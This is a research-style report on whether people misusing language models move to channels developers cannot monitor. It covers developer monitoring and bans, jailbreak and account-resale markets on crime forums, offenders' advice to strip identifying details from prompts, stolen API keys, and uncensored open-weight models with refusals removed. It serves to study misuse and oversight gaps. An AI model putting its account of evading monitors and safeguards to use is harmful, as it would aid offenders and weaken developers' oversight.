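# Do malicious users move to AI channels that nobody monitors, and how far does this distort what developers see?

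## Which AI channels developers can watch, and what counts as displacement

Some people seek help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or other harm from large language models, which are AI systems that write text and computer code on request. The companies that develop the best-known models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), look for such misuse in the requests that reach their own services. They use what they find to guide their safeguards, and much of the public discussion of AI-assisted crime draws on it. But a developer's own app is only one of several channels through which people can reach a language model, and the developer sees little or nothing of what happens on some of the others. Someone who expects to get caught on one channel has a reason to try another.

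### How a developer learns of misuse

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company monitors conversations as they happen. It uses classifiers, which are versions of Claude that are each prompted or trained to recognise one type of violation. When a classifier detects a violation, such as an attempt to produce spam, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

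Many harmful projects look innocent when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic therefore also summarises individual interactions and analyses each account's summaries together, which can reveal an automated propaganda operation that no single message would expose. Staff then review the flagged users and act if they confirm a violation, according to Anthropic's description of how it monitors Claude's use of computers on a customer's behalf. Investigators also follow leads from industry reports, partners, and the hacker forums and messaging channels where offenders talk.

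Ban counts are a poor measure of misuse, although bans are the usual sanction and the easiest part of the process to count. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). This increase does not show that misuse grew eightfold, because the totals include accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on which countries may use Claude, one person can hold many accounts, and some bans are mistakes (the company reversed 42,000 in the first half of 2026, after 398,000 appeals).

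Only a few cases reach the public. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists sharing as the last of six steps, after detecting, investigating, attributing, banning and strengthening defences, and the company shares "when relevant". Published cases can also lack detail. When OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign in October 2026, it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

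All of this comes from the developers, who have products to sell and a reputation for safety to protect. Outsiders have had little chance to check it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 test of commercial tools for spotting misuse, could not include the large developers' in-house systems and notes that no public evaluation of them existed. So even on the best-watched channels, nobody outside the companies knows what share of misuse the monitoring catches.

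### Seven channels, and how much a developer sees on each

Monitored traffic means requests that a developer can read or scan and can link to an account it can ban. A channel may meet some of these conditions but not others.

| Channel | Who can read the text | Who knows the user | Who can cut access | Who can publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The developer | The developer, as far as the account details are true | The developer | The developer |
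| Developer API (access for other companies' software) | The developer, while it keeps logs | The business customer; the developer may know only the customer | The developer, for the customer; the customer, for its own users | The developer |
| Enterprise contract without data retention | The customer; the developer's automated checks, in passing | The customer | The developer and the customer | The developer in outline; the customer in detail |
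| Cloud platform | Usually the cloud company; the developer on some platforms | The cloud company's customer; the cloud company may know only the customer | The cloud company, and the developer where it runs the service | Whichever company does the monitoring |
| Reseller | The reseller, and the developer or cloud company that serves the model | The reseller, if anyone | The reseller; the developer, once it finds the reseller's accounts | The developer, or researchers who study the reseller |
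| Stolen key | The company that serves the model, within the victim's contract | Perhaps only the thief; the company sees the victim's name | The company, or the victim by cancelling the key | The company, the victim or a security firm |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The user | The user; a hosting company knows its customer | Nobody, on the user's own machine; a hosting company, on a rented one | Outside investigators, from traces left elsewhere |

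The main difficulty in monitoring the API is identifying who is using it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include both prompts and answers. But the account usually belongs to a business that has built a product on the model, and the prompts come from that business's users. Anthropic lets business customers choose whether to pass on a scrambled identifier for each end user. If a customer doesn't, a scammer can share one account with a thousand honest people, and the developer must either ask the customer to find the scammer or cut off everyone.

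Zero data retention weakens the other part, the reading. Under such a contract, which banks, hospitals and law firms often require, the developer does not store prompts or answers after processing them. Monitoring continues in a reduced form. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction alone, while some serious risks become visible only across several. This admission deserves some weight because OpenAI was promoting no-retention access at the time.

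Both companies have since designed ways around the problem, which differ in what the developer learns. OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns across related requests and shows staff the category and severity of the activity, but never the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them. Because the developers approve applicants, a malicious user is unlikely to get one of these contracts in his own name and more likely to use credentials stolen from an honest customer. Anthropic reports that it has seen such thefts and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

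When companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out other developers' models on their cloud platforms, the monitoring shifts from the developer to the platform company. Microsoft states that OpenAI cannot see prompts sent to the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts. Microsoft employees review flagged samples instead, and approved customers can switch off both the storage and the human review, though automated review may continue. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says it gives model providers no access to customers' prompts on Bedrock, its service for renting models. For two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and may have people review it, but does not share it with Anthropic. Customers in Anthropic's enterprise scheme are exempt until the end of 2026.

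Small contractual differences affect what developers can watch. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles the data on one version of its service at Google Cloud, while Google handles it on another. The same document says that retained data from Claude Fable and Mythos stays inside the cloud provider's environment. Google describes the same arrangement differently, telling customers in its documentation that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. Google also exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging by default when they use its ordinary models. A person banned from ChatGPT could therefore be unknown to the cloud company that hosts the same model, unless the two firms share information.

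When people use a model through a reseller or a stolen key, their text usually still reaches a company that could scan it, but under someone else's name. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how an intruder who controls a customer's cloud identity can sell model access to others while the customer pays. Any misuse then appears to come from the customer.

When someone self-hosts a model, its developer sees neither the text nor the user's name. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the developer can no longer observe or trace its use after release. A developer can supply filters with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls these trivial to disable for someone who has the model. Some researchers have tried training the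 model itself to produce a detectable signal in its output when it is misused, but *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) calls this a false promise.

Even here, some monitoring is possible, because large models need powerful computers and many people rent them. The rental company could in theory check its customers' identities or look for suspicious patterns of use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses both ideas and describes major hurdles, including privacy law, cost and the difficulty of distinguishing harmful computation from ordinary use.

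### Five kinds of behaviour that people call displacement

Displacement occurs when a malicious user moves from one channel to another because the first is watched or restricted. In criminology, the standard example is a burglar who tries the next street when police patrol this one. In discussions of AI, the word is used loosely for at least five kinds of behaviour, each of which affects a developer's records differently.

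Suppose a developer bans a man who uses its consumer chatbot to write scam messages. He may install an open-weight model and carry on, which is displacement in the plain sense, or he may give up because the alternatives are too much trouble. In both cases the developer's logs contain a history of requests, a ban and then nothing, so the developer cannot tell from them whether the ban stopped some fraud or only pushed it out of sight. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as forums or the tools that turn up in later attacks.

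A banned user may also come back under a new account. If investigators recognise him, they learn how little the ban hindered him. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) records one such return, by an influence operation of likely Russian origin. If they don't recognise him, the developer counts him as a new offender and overestimates the number of culprits. This is the only one of the five cases in which monitoring can make misuse look more widespread than it is.

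The Russian operation also used several channels at once. It had ChatGPT write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The developer then sees only part of the work, possibly the least interesting part, and because the account stays active, nothing suggests that anything is missing. Often no displacement has taken place, because people combine models for their different strengths, such as video or code.

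Offenders who avoid monitored channels from the start, perhaps because they have read that developers ban people, are the hardest to study because they leave no trace. Strictly speaking they have not moved, but they are missing from the developer's data for the same reason as those who left. By contrast, someone who runs an open-weight model because it is free or works offline has not been displaced, since they would run it even if no developer had ever banned anyone. A count of criminals on open-weight models therefore doesn't measure how many were driven there.

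### Why the missing users matter

A hypothetical town puts a speed camera on its main road, and the locals soon learn where it is. Some brake just before it and others take the back lane, while the camera still photographs visitors and absent-minded drivers. After a year, the council looks through the pictures and decides that speeding is mostly a problem with visitors. The pictures are genuine, but the council has mistaken the drivers it caught for a fair sample of the drivers who speed. A second year of pictures would only make it more certain of the wrong conclusion.

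The council also undercounts speeding, but that is a separate and milder error. If drivers in the back lane were just like those on the main road, the council would still have the right idea of who speeds. The selection effect is the error that arises because the two groups differ. With AI misuse, the obvious worry is that careful and skilled offenders stay out of view, so developers see mostly clumsy ones and underestimate how much AI helps serious crime. The opposite distortion is also possible, because companies may prefer to publish spectacular cases. The size of the error depends on how many offenders are missing and how much they differ from those developers see.

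### Three views of what developers miss

One view is that most misuse stays on mainstream services because they are good, cheap and easy to use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, quotes forum users who thought that a chatbot sold for crime did nothing a jailbroken ChatGPT could not do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. The study also found that safeguards hinder beginners.

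A rival view is that capable offenders move to open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but names highly motivated actors as a concern. Uncensored models are plentiful. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals. The count does not show who uses these models or for what.

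These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because most offenders could be beginners on ChatGPT while a few experts running models on their own machines cause most of the serious harm. The remaining dispute is over whether those experts gain enough from privacy to accept a weaker or less convenient model.

Much hidden use may still pass through developers' servers, by way of resellers, stolen keys and criminal chatbots (chat services sold to offenders). *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms* reports that these chatbots run both on commercial APIs and on uncensored open-weight models. When they use commercial APIs, the requests already pass through a company's systems under someone else's name. Better detection could identify those requests, but not ones typed into a model on a private computer.

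Each view also implies different evidence. If offenders mostly stay put, many banned users should return under new accounts, and outside investigators should keep finding the familiar commercial models in attacks. If the skilled offenders have left, investigators should find open-weight models in the more sophisticated attacks. If hidden use runs through developers' servers, investigators should again find commercial models, but used through accounts that belong to someone other than the attacker.

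## The view that most misuse still happens on mainstream services

Like most customers, fraudsters want a language model that gives good answers at a low price, with nothing to install. Mainstream services offer that, and on this view a few refusals and the risk of a ban are not enough to send most offenders elsewhere.

### The argument from convenience

Offenders who try the alternatives often complain about them. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), forum users of all skill levels were looking into self-hosted models, mainly to escape moderation and bans, but commercial models remained more productive, even for people with openly malicious aims. One seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". The digest also cites a comparison by the makers of a legitimate security-testing tool, in which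 commercial models reliably wrote working test code for about three cents per software flaw and locally hosted models were marked as often broken. Check Point sells protection against cyberattacks, but this finding doesn't obviously help its sales, since a threat from private models that nobody can switch off would be more frightening. A bigger problem is that open-weight models improve quickly, so a comparison from early 2026 may no longer hold.

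Cost also favours the mainstream services. Forum users whom Check Point Research followed estimated that a capable private set-up costs $5,000 to $50,000. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a seller who offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each. Someone Google kept banning could buy about 60 of these accounts for the price of the cheapest private set-up. The comparison is rough, because the seller may have been a swindler and a smaller model will run on a gaming computer that the offender already owns. Still, it suggests that bans give offenders little reason to leave as long as new accounts are cheap.

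Most offenders also lack the skills that would make a private model worth the trouble. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that cybercrime has long depended on ready-made scripts, website templates and rented services, so few of the people involved need to program well. Their bottleneck is dull work, such as answering customers, filling websites with text and maintaining dozens of fake accounts.

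Much of this work doesn't require a jailbreak. Forum users in the Cambridge study asked ChatGPT to expand a paragraph for a spam blog, outline an e-book or write a script that sorts email, and honest people make the same requests every day. Such users meet few refusals, so they have little reason to look for an uncensored model. But a developer's classifiers are also unlikely to flag these requests, so developers could miss most misuse even if convenience does keep it on mainstream services.

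### How the Cambridge researchers studied the forums

The most thorough evidence for this view comes from the Cambridge researchers. They used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. The forums' topics include general hacking, stolen accounts, cheating in video games, search-engine fraud and romance scams. The researchers searched for words such as "AI", "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude", and kept every matching thread that began in or after November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

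There were too many threads to read closely, so the team combined software with hand coding. A program sorted the threads into 122 topics by similarity of wording, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI to follow over time. None of the 11 exceeded 100 threads in any month. These counts understate the volume because the program left many threads unsorted, including 43.7% of those on six AI boards that the researchers used to check it.

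Two people coded 3,203 threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team drew 300 of the threads at random across dates and forums, 300 more across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model running on the researchers' own machines had labelled as relevant to AI-assisted programming. The model's selection did not represent the forums well. About a fifth of the threads it chose were unrelated to the subject, and the rest heavily overrepresented programming. The Cambridge researchers write that the random samples revealed more common uses that the model had missed.

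The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads, almost as many as the previous three years. This may reflect a surge of interest in AI, wider collection, or both. The researchers read only 575 threads for this extension, and the language model had picked at least 548 of them. The findings for 2026 therefore rest mainly on a sampling method that they had already found to overrepresent talk of coding.

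### What they found

Until late 2024, sellers advertised purpose-built criminal chatbots on most of the major forums, and many people asked for free access. But the Cambridge researchers found hardly any posts describing a successful result, and interest had been falling since early 2024 as users turned to jailbreaks for mainstream models. In a separate count of product names, ChatGPT appeared in the most threads over the period. WormGPT, the best known of the criminal chatbots, appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any one time.

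The researchers tracked ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, all commercial products, but no open-weight family such as Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. Their count therefore can't show whether mainstream products are discussed more than self-hosted models, only that they are discussed more than WormGPT. The study's only evidence on self-hosted models is the researchers' reading of the posts, in which users shared jailbreaks for offline models but found those models slower, weaker and demanding to run.

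The trade in ordinary accounts is better evidence that offenders want the mainstream products, because people paid for them. The study describes a busy resale market for chatbot accounts, along with requests for help getting round bans, much like earlier forum requests about social media. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a security vendor's review, also reports sales of shared accounts and brokered API keys. But the motives are mixed, and many of the buyers in the Cambridge data had simply hit their usage limits and wanted a cheaper premium plan. Since January 2026 the researchers have also seen more swindlers who pretend to resell access to Claude. These scams are profitable only when enough people want real access, but they make the number of advertisements a poor measure of sales.

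Use of Claude spread quickly on the forums from January 2026, mostly for "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in plain language and the model writes it. The researchers say this happened when legitimate software companies were also adopting Claude on a large scale. Most of the coding was generic work for an illegal business, such as building a website, and beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Another common complaint was that finished AI projects didn't make money. The sampling problem makes it hard to say how common vibe coding had become. However, the number of threads naming Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, and that count does not depend on the language model's choices.

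### Guardrails, and a price for getting past them

Hughes, Collier and Thomas found "compelling evidence" that guardrails (the training and filters that make a model refuse) hold beginners back, a conclusion they acknowledge may seem odd in a paper critical of the AI industry. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. By 2026 the methods on offer had become elaborate. A determined person could still get past the refusals, but having to do so repeatedly made it hard to build a large, automated business on a jailbroken model.

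The Cambridge researchers also propose a way to measure this effect. Some forum users sold fake nude images of real people, and in 2023 one seller charged $1 per picture, with a discount for larger orders. Hardly anyone would have paid if any chatbot had produced such images on request. The price therefore reflects the skill and effort needed to get past the safeguards, and changes in it could show whether they are getting stronger or weaker. In early 2026 xAI's Grok let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people with few restrictions. The price should have dropped as a result, so a price series covering that period would have been a good test of the measure, but the researchers did not build one.

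Price is an ambiguous measure of where misuse happens. It falls if a mainstream model drops its guardrails, which moves misuse onto a developer's servers, but it also falls if an open-weight model becomes good enough to do the same job, which moves misuse away from them. Anyone using the measure would have to compare several prices, such as those of a forbidden service and a plain resold account on the same model, and control for quality. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security vendor BI.ZONE, found subscriptions to uncensored models priced from $6 to $990 a month, depending on the features, so an average would mean very little.

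### What counts of model names can prove

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) has the most striking figure in support of the mainstream view. The American security company counted references to AI models in forums during 2025 and found that ChatGPT was mentioned 550% more often than any other model (6.5 times as often). Gemini, Claude, Grok and the self-hosted DeepSeek made up the rest of the leading group, and WormGPT came tenth.

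The report says that this mainly reflects ChatGPT's general popularity. Some of the posters were not criminals, and people often write "ChatGPT" when they mean any language model. Mentions rose when a company released a new version, when users disliked one, or when a service went down. The largest jump for Grok followed its racist and antisemitic output. A complaint about an outage suggests that the poster was using the service, but not necessarily for misuse. On its web page for the report, CrowdStrike gives the same figure as mentions "in criminal forums" and does not say that the count includes ordinary users.

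Other groups have also found mainstream models in the lead, but by different margins. Dupont and colleagues examined 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025, using data from Flare Systems, a security company that employs one of the researchers. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI tools, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, less than twice the 17 that mentioned DeepSeek. Claude appeared in 12 and Gemini in 6. Criminal products were much more prominent than in the Cambridge count, with 50 threads discussing 27 of them, although many posters were asking whether the products were real or warning others that they were scams. Both academic groups conclude that few people used these tools successfully, which they could learn only by reading what posters said about them.

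BI.ZONE sorted over 7,400 AI-related posts by subject instead of by product. More than 77% concerned ways to get around the restrictions of public models, 22% concerned uncensored models, and about 1% concerned using AI throughout an attack. Sorting by subject gives more direct evidence of which channel people choose, because someone looking for a jailbreak presumably intends to use the model it unlocks. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* likewise found that most offenders exploited existing models because that was cheaper and more reliable than building their own. However, ReliaQuest also sees a growing preference for uncensored open-weight models.

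The totals vary too much to be a reliable measure of misuse. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, from another security vendor, counts over 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026, including posts in closed chat channels. Dupont's team began with 12,707 threads and kept 163, after dropping bare lists of tools and discussions of pornographic images and dubious investment schemes. A vendor that sells protection from AI-assisted crime has some reason to prefer the broader definition.

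Repeatedly counting mentions of models on the same forums, by the same rules, could still show whether attention is shifting from one kind of model to another. But the number of mentions does not measure what share of misuse happens on each kind, because one person may mention ChatGPT forty times in a week while another uses it for fraud for a year and never mentions it.

### Who does not post

Forums give an unrepresentative sample of offenders. The Cambridge data come from forums that anyone can join, and the researchers acknowledge that this excludes invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who talk only in private. Some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Open forums are full of beginners, who are most likely to rely on a mainstream chatbot, and this biases the sample towards the conclusion that mainstream chatbots dominate. Skilled developers leave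 fewer traces on open forums, as Check Point also observes.

Dupont's study partly answers this objection. Nearly half of its threads came from XSS and Exploit, two forums that admit members by invitation or after vetting, and the researchers rated 31.9% of all threads as showing high technical expertise. Commercial models still featured heavily. But the study does not break down the model counts by expertise, so ChatGPT's lead could have come from novices while experts favoured DeepSeek. Some posters may not have been offenders, since police and security firms have undercover analysts on these forums, who must post regularly to stay credible.

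Even when offenders do post, it is hard to interpret what they leave out. Dupont's team points out that criminals keep valuable methods to themselves to protect their income and avoid the police. Forum users who had found a reliable way to misuse Claude would be foolish to publish it, because that would help Anthropic block it. Advertisers, who want to attract buyers, exaggerate instead, and Sophos notes that many of the claims it collected were marketing that it had not validated.

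Posters in Dupont and colleagues' data knew they might be monitored. They broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and advised one another to remove identifying details from their prompts and word them vaguely. People who follow this advice stay on the monitored channel but become harder to recognise there. Only 3.2% of the coded material dealt with such security fears, compared with 12.8% on getting round refusals, which suggests that refusals bothered offenders more than surveillance did. But the most cautious people are the least likely to discuss their precautions on a forum, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

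### Would real success leave traces?

The Cambridge researchers anticipate the objection that successful users keep quiet. They argue that if AI were giving offenders large gains, sellers would advertise the resulting tools on the forums, and members would write guides or show off to win status. Earlier criminal innovations produced this kind of secondary market. The argument is also consistent with the researchers' own data, in which users discuss their methods at length in spam blogging, social media bots and romance scams, where AI does seem to help.

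This comparison is the best part of the reply, and it suggests that AI is unlikely to have transformed what ordinary forum users do without anyone noticing. It is weaker evidence about groups that use AI only for their own work, because a gang that saves a week of programming has nothing to sell and no reason to seek recognition from strangers.

The researchers' own treatment of one topic also weakens the reply. Threads about writing articles automatically peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily, which they interpret as users no longer needing to ask once the methods worked. Talk of criminal chatbots declined too, but they attribute that to disappointment. They may well be right both times, and the many complaints they had read about the chatbots support the second interpretation. But if discussion can fall either because a method failed or because it became routine,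 a lack of discussion about, say, AI-run ransomware cannot by itself show that nobody is doing it.

The reply also concerns how much AI helps offenders, whereas a developer trying to judge its blind spot needs to know which models they use. The traces are probably biased towards mainstream services. A jailbreak for ChatGPT may last a week, so users have to keep asking for new ones, and banned users return to the forum to buy another account. A jailbreak for a downloaded model works for as long as the owner keeps the file, and an uncensored model doesn't need one. Users of these models might ask for advice once and then have no reason to post again. BI.ZONE's ratio of 77% to 22% could therefore arise even if the two channels carried similar amounts of misuse, because people using mainstream services have to ask for help several times as often.

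## The view that capable offenders move to open-weight models

The offenders who leave the fewest traces on forums may also have the strongest reason to run an open-weight model on a private machine, where no provider reads requests, keeps logs or bans accounts. On this view, offenders with the most to lose from exposure leave monitored services first because they benefit most from leaving, and developers end up studying those who remain.

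### Who gains most from leaving

A beginner who writes scam emails loses one cheap account if he is banned. A professional hacker risks more, because his requests may reveal his targets and the tools he is building, and a developer who notices this can warn the victims or share the evidence. He is also more likely to be able to run an open-weight model himself. Many users of cybercrime forums would struggle to do so, since Sophos found them asking one another for help with basic set-up and access.

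Besides privacy, open-weight models offer offenders stability. A commercial model may start refusing requests it used to accept, or its developer may retire it, but a downloaded model stays the same. Honest users value this too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists stability among the benefits of open-weight models.

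### How researchers count uncensored models

Many models that don't refuse requests are publicly available. People make them by retraining an open-weight model to comply or by suppressing whatever inside it produces refusals. Two teams have counted these models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, and got very different totals.

10a Labs, the AI security firm that published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched model names for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific makers had uploaded. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30.3% of them as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, which other people had compressed to run on ordinary hardware. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models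 it had misclassified or missed. The search could easily have missed models whose names contained none of the terms.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models by tracing what each model was built from. People who publish a model often mention which earlier model they started from and which data they trained it on. The researchers mapped these relationships for 17,104 models, starting with 1,218 that they had already labelled as uncensored and 171 labelled datasets. A program then spread the labels through the map, on the assumption that a model with an uncensored parent and toxic training data is probably uncensored too. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The team tested 84 of these at random and all were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. About two thirds of the models in the map were uncensored, but the map was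 not a random sample of Hugging Face, so this share can't be generalised to all open-weight models.

Most of the difference between 10a Labs' 3,471 and Lin and colleagues' 11,598 comes from what the teams counted. 10a Labs lists compressed copies separately, while Lin's team includes them in the total. Lin's team also counts models that never had safeguards, such as an early model from the French company Mistral that has over 19 million downloads and that developers use to build many kinds of products. 10a Labs' originals and copies add up to 11,635, which is close to Lin's figure only by coincidence, because the definitions differ and 10a Labs kept collecting until March 2026, months after Lin's paper came out.

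Both counts may understate the supply, because some standard models rarely refuse, and offenders who can use those don't need altered copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, an earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that altered, or "uncensored," models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

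Deleting an uncensored model from Hugging Face has little effect once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, spread across different accounts, file formats and libraries that no single company controls. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they studied had reached five other platforms. Copying is concentrated in fewer accounts than making the originals is. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a library could slow the spread by acting against the accounts that copy the most. But one of those three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that the account's models still circulate.

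The number of new applications built on uncensored models began to accelerate months before the supply of those models jumped. It grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, which 10a Labs attributes to easier installation. In November 2025 the removal of refusals became largely automatic, and the number of new original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. If 10a Labs is right, a shortage of models had not been holding users back, and the number of uploads is a poor guide to how many people use the models.

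### How forum users weigh the alternatives

The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek "climbed sharply", and presents this as a sign of where skilled offenders are going. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards ranked models by how readily they complied, and some members removed the models' refusals on their own.

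The growth figures in the Help Net Security article don't fit this view very well. Discussion of jailbreaks, still the largest topic, grew by about three quarters, while discussion of AI as a whole grew by 45%, so jailbreaking's share of the conversation rose by about a fifth. This happened during the months when skilled users were supposedly moving to models that hardly need a jailbreak. Beginners might account for the rise, and skilled users could still have moved. But the article gives no growth figure for discussion of open-weight models, so readers can't tell whether it grew faster than discussion of AI in general.

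Not everyone who discusses an open-weight model runs it privately. One reseller in Bitsight's data offered GLM for about a twentieth of the official price. Its customers send their requests to a stranger's server, so they give up the privacy that is supposed to be the reason for moving to open-weight models.

ReliaQuest, another security vendor, gives the clearest account of how offenders choose models. Commercial models still appeal to those who want high-quality output or deep research, but many offenders seem willing to accept a weaker model that is predictable, runs locally and can't be cut off by a provider. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models' censorship had grown with every update and had long made them unusable. ReliaQuest concludes that safeguards are still worth having because they push offenders towards worse tools.

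This evidence consists of quoted posts, with no count of how many people hold each opinion, and some posts contradict the view. In one thread, a user argued that the only stable option was the special access that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted security professionals. Several others asked how to get it, and a seller raised the asking price for such accounts from $140 to $600. ReliaQuest could not verify the offers. If they were genuine, some offenders sought reliable access by posing as trusted customers of the companies that monitor them.

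Flashpoint makes the strongest claim, that offenders now produce malicious code and phishing messages mostly inside their own closed systems, creating a "major visibility gap" for defenders. It does not count these systems or explain how it could observe them. Its collection of 22 million posts cannot make up for this, since by its own account the channels contain a lot of spam and sales talk. Flashpoint also argues that offenders need public forums less because they have learned to run AI tools themselves. That may be right, but it means that both busy and quiet forums can be taken as evidence of enthusiasm for AI, so it is hard to see what forum evidence could count against the claim. Flashpoint sells intelligence from closed criminal forums, and its report ends by advising companies to use such intelligence.

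Some users take up open-weight models but keep using closed ones. The Italian security company Cyberoo describes a forum thread whose members assigned different parts of a job to different models, including Claude, Gemini and uncensored versions of GLM and Qwen. Anthropic and Google could still see part of such a job.

### Other explanations for the same figures

Downloading an uncensored model is not a crime, and there are lawful reasons to want one. For example, commercial models may refuse to help a security tester whom a company has hired to attack its network. 10a Labs classed 411 (25%) of the 1,643 applications it found on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve either lawful or harmful purposes. The most common type was a general chatbot (37%), followed by security tools and document-processing software (16% each).

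The 25% figure counts software rather than offences. It would include a "malware generator" that a student published to impress his friends, even if it didn't work. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. Some criminals may use these programs heavily without starring them, but a gang with a profitable tool has little reason to publish its code.

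Much of the demand is for sexual content. Lin and colleagues found that web services built on uncensored models offered erotic role-play and storytelling, among other things, and that erotic role-play was also one of the main uses on underground forums. They treat all of it as cybercriminal activity, along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play sexualised children, which many countries punish severely. But erotic fiction about adults is generally legal, so including it overstates how much of the demand is criminal. They found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on the three underground forums they searched.

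Forum users may be turning to open-weight models because these models have become more popular with developers generally. By August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight and seven of them were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Technically, a technology newsletter, reports that Chinese open-weight models had gone from a negligible share of OpenRouter's traffic to the majority. Mentions of GLM and DeepSeek would therefore have risen on criminal forums even if no developer had banned anyone. Bitsight compared AI talk with ordinary crime vocabulary, such as "phishing", but that only adjusts for how busy the forums were. To separate displacement from general popularity, Bitsight would have to compare the growth in criminals'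 mentions with the growth among programmers in general, and repeat the comparison after a wave of bans.

Members of the Russian- and Chinese-language boards also ranked models by how readily they assist with crime, which the models' general popularity can't explain. Ordinary programmers choose GLM because it is cheap and good, and they have little reason to rank models this way. The ranking is better evidence for the view than the rise in mentions, because it shows people choosing open-weight models to escape restrictions. It doesn't show that they were skilled, or that they would have stayed on ChatGPT if it had been less strict.

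### How much quality an offender gives up

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters were released on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

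The gap is wider for hacking, which matters more here. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July that year, AISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind closed models on short exercises that each test a particular skill. It was nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

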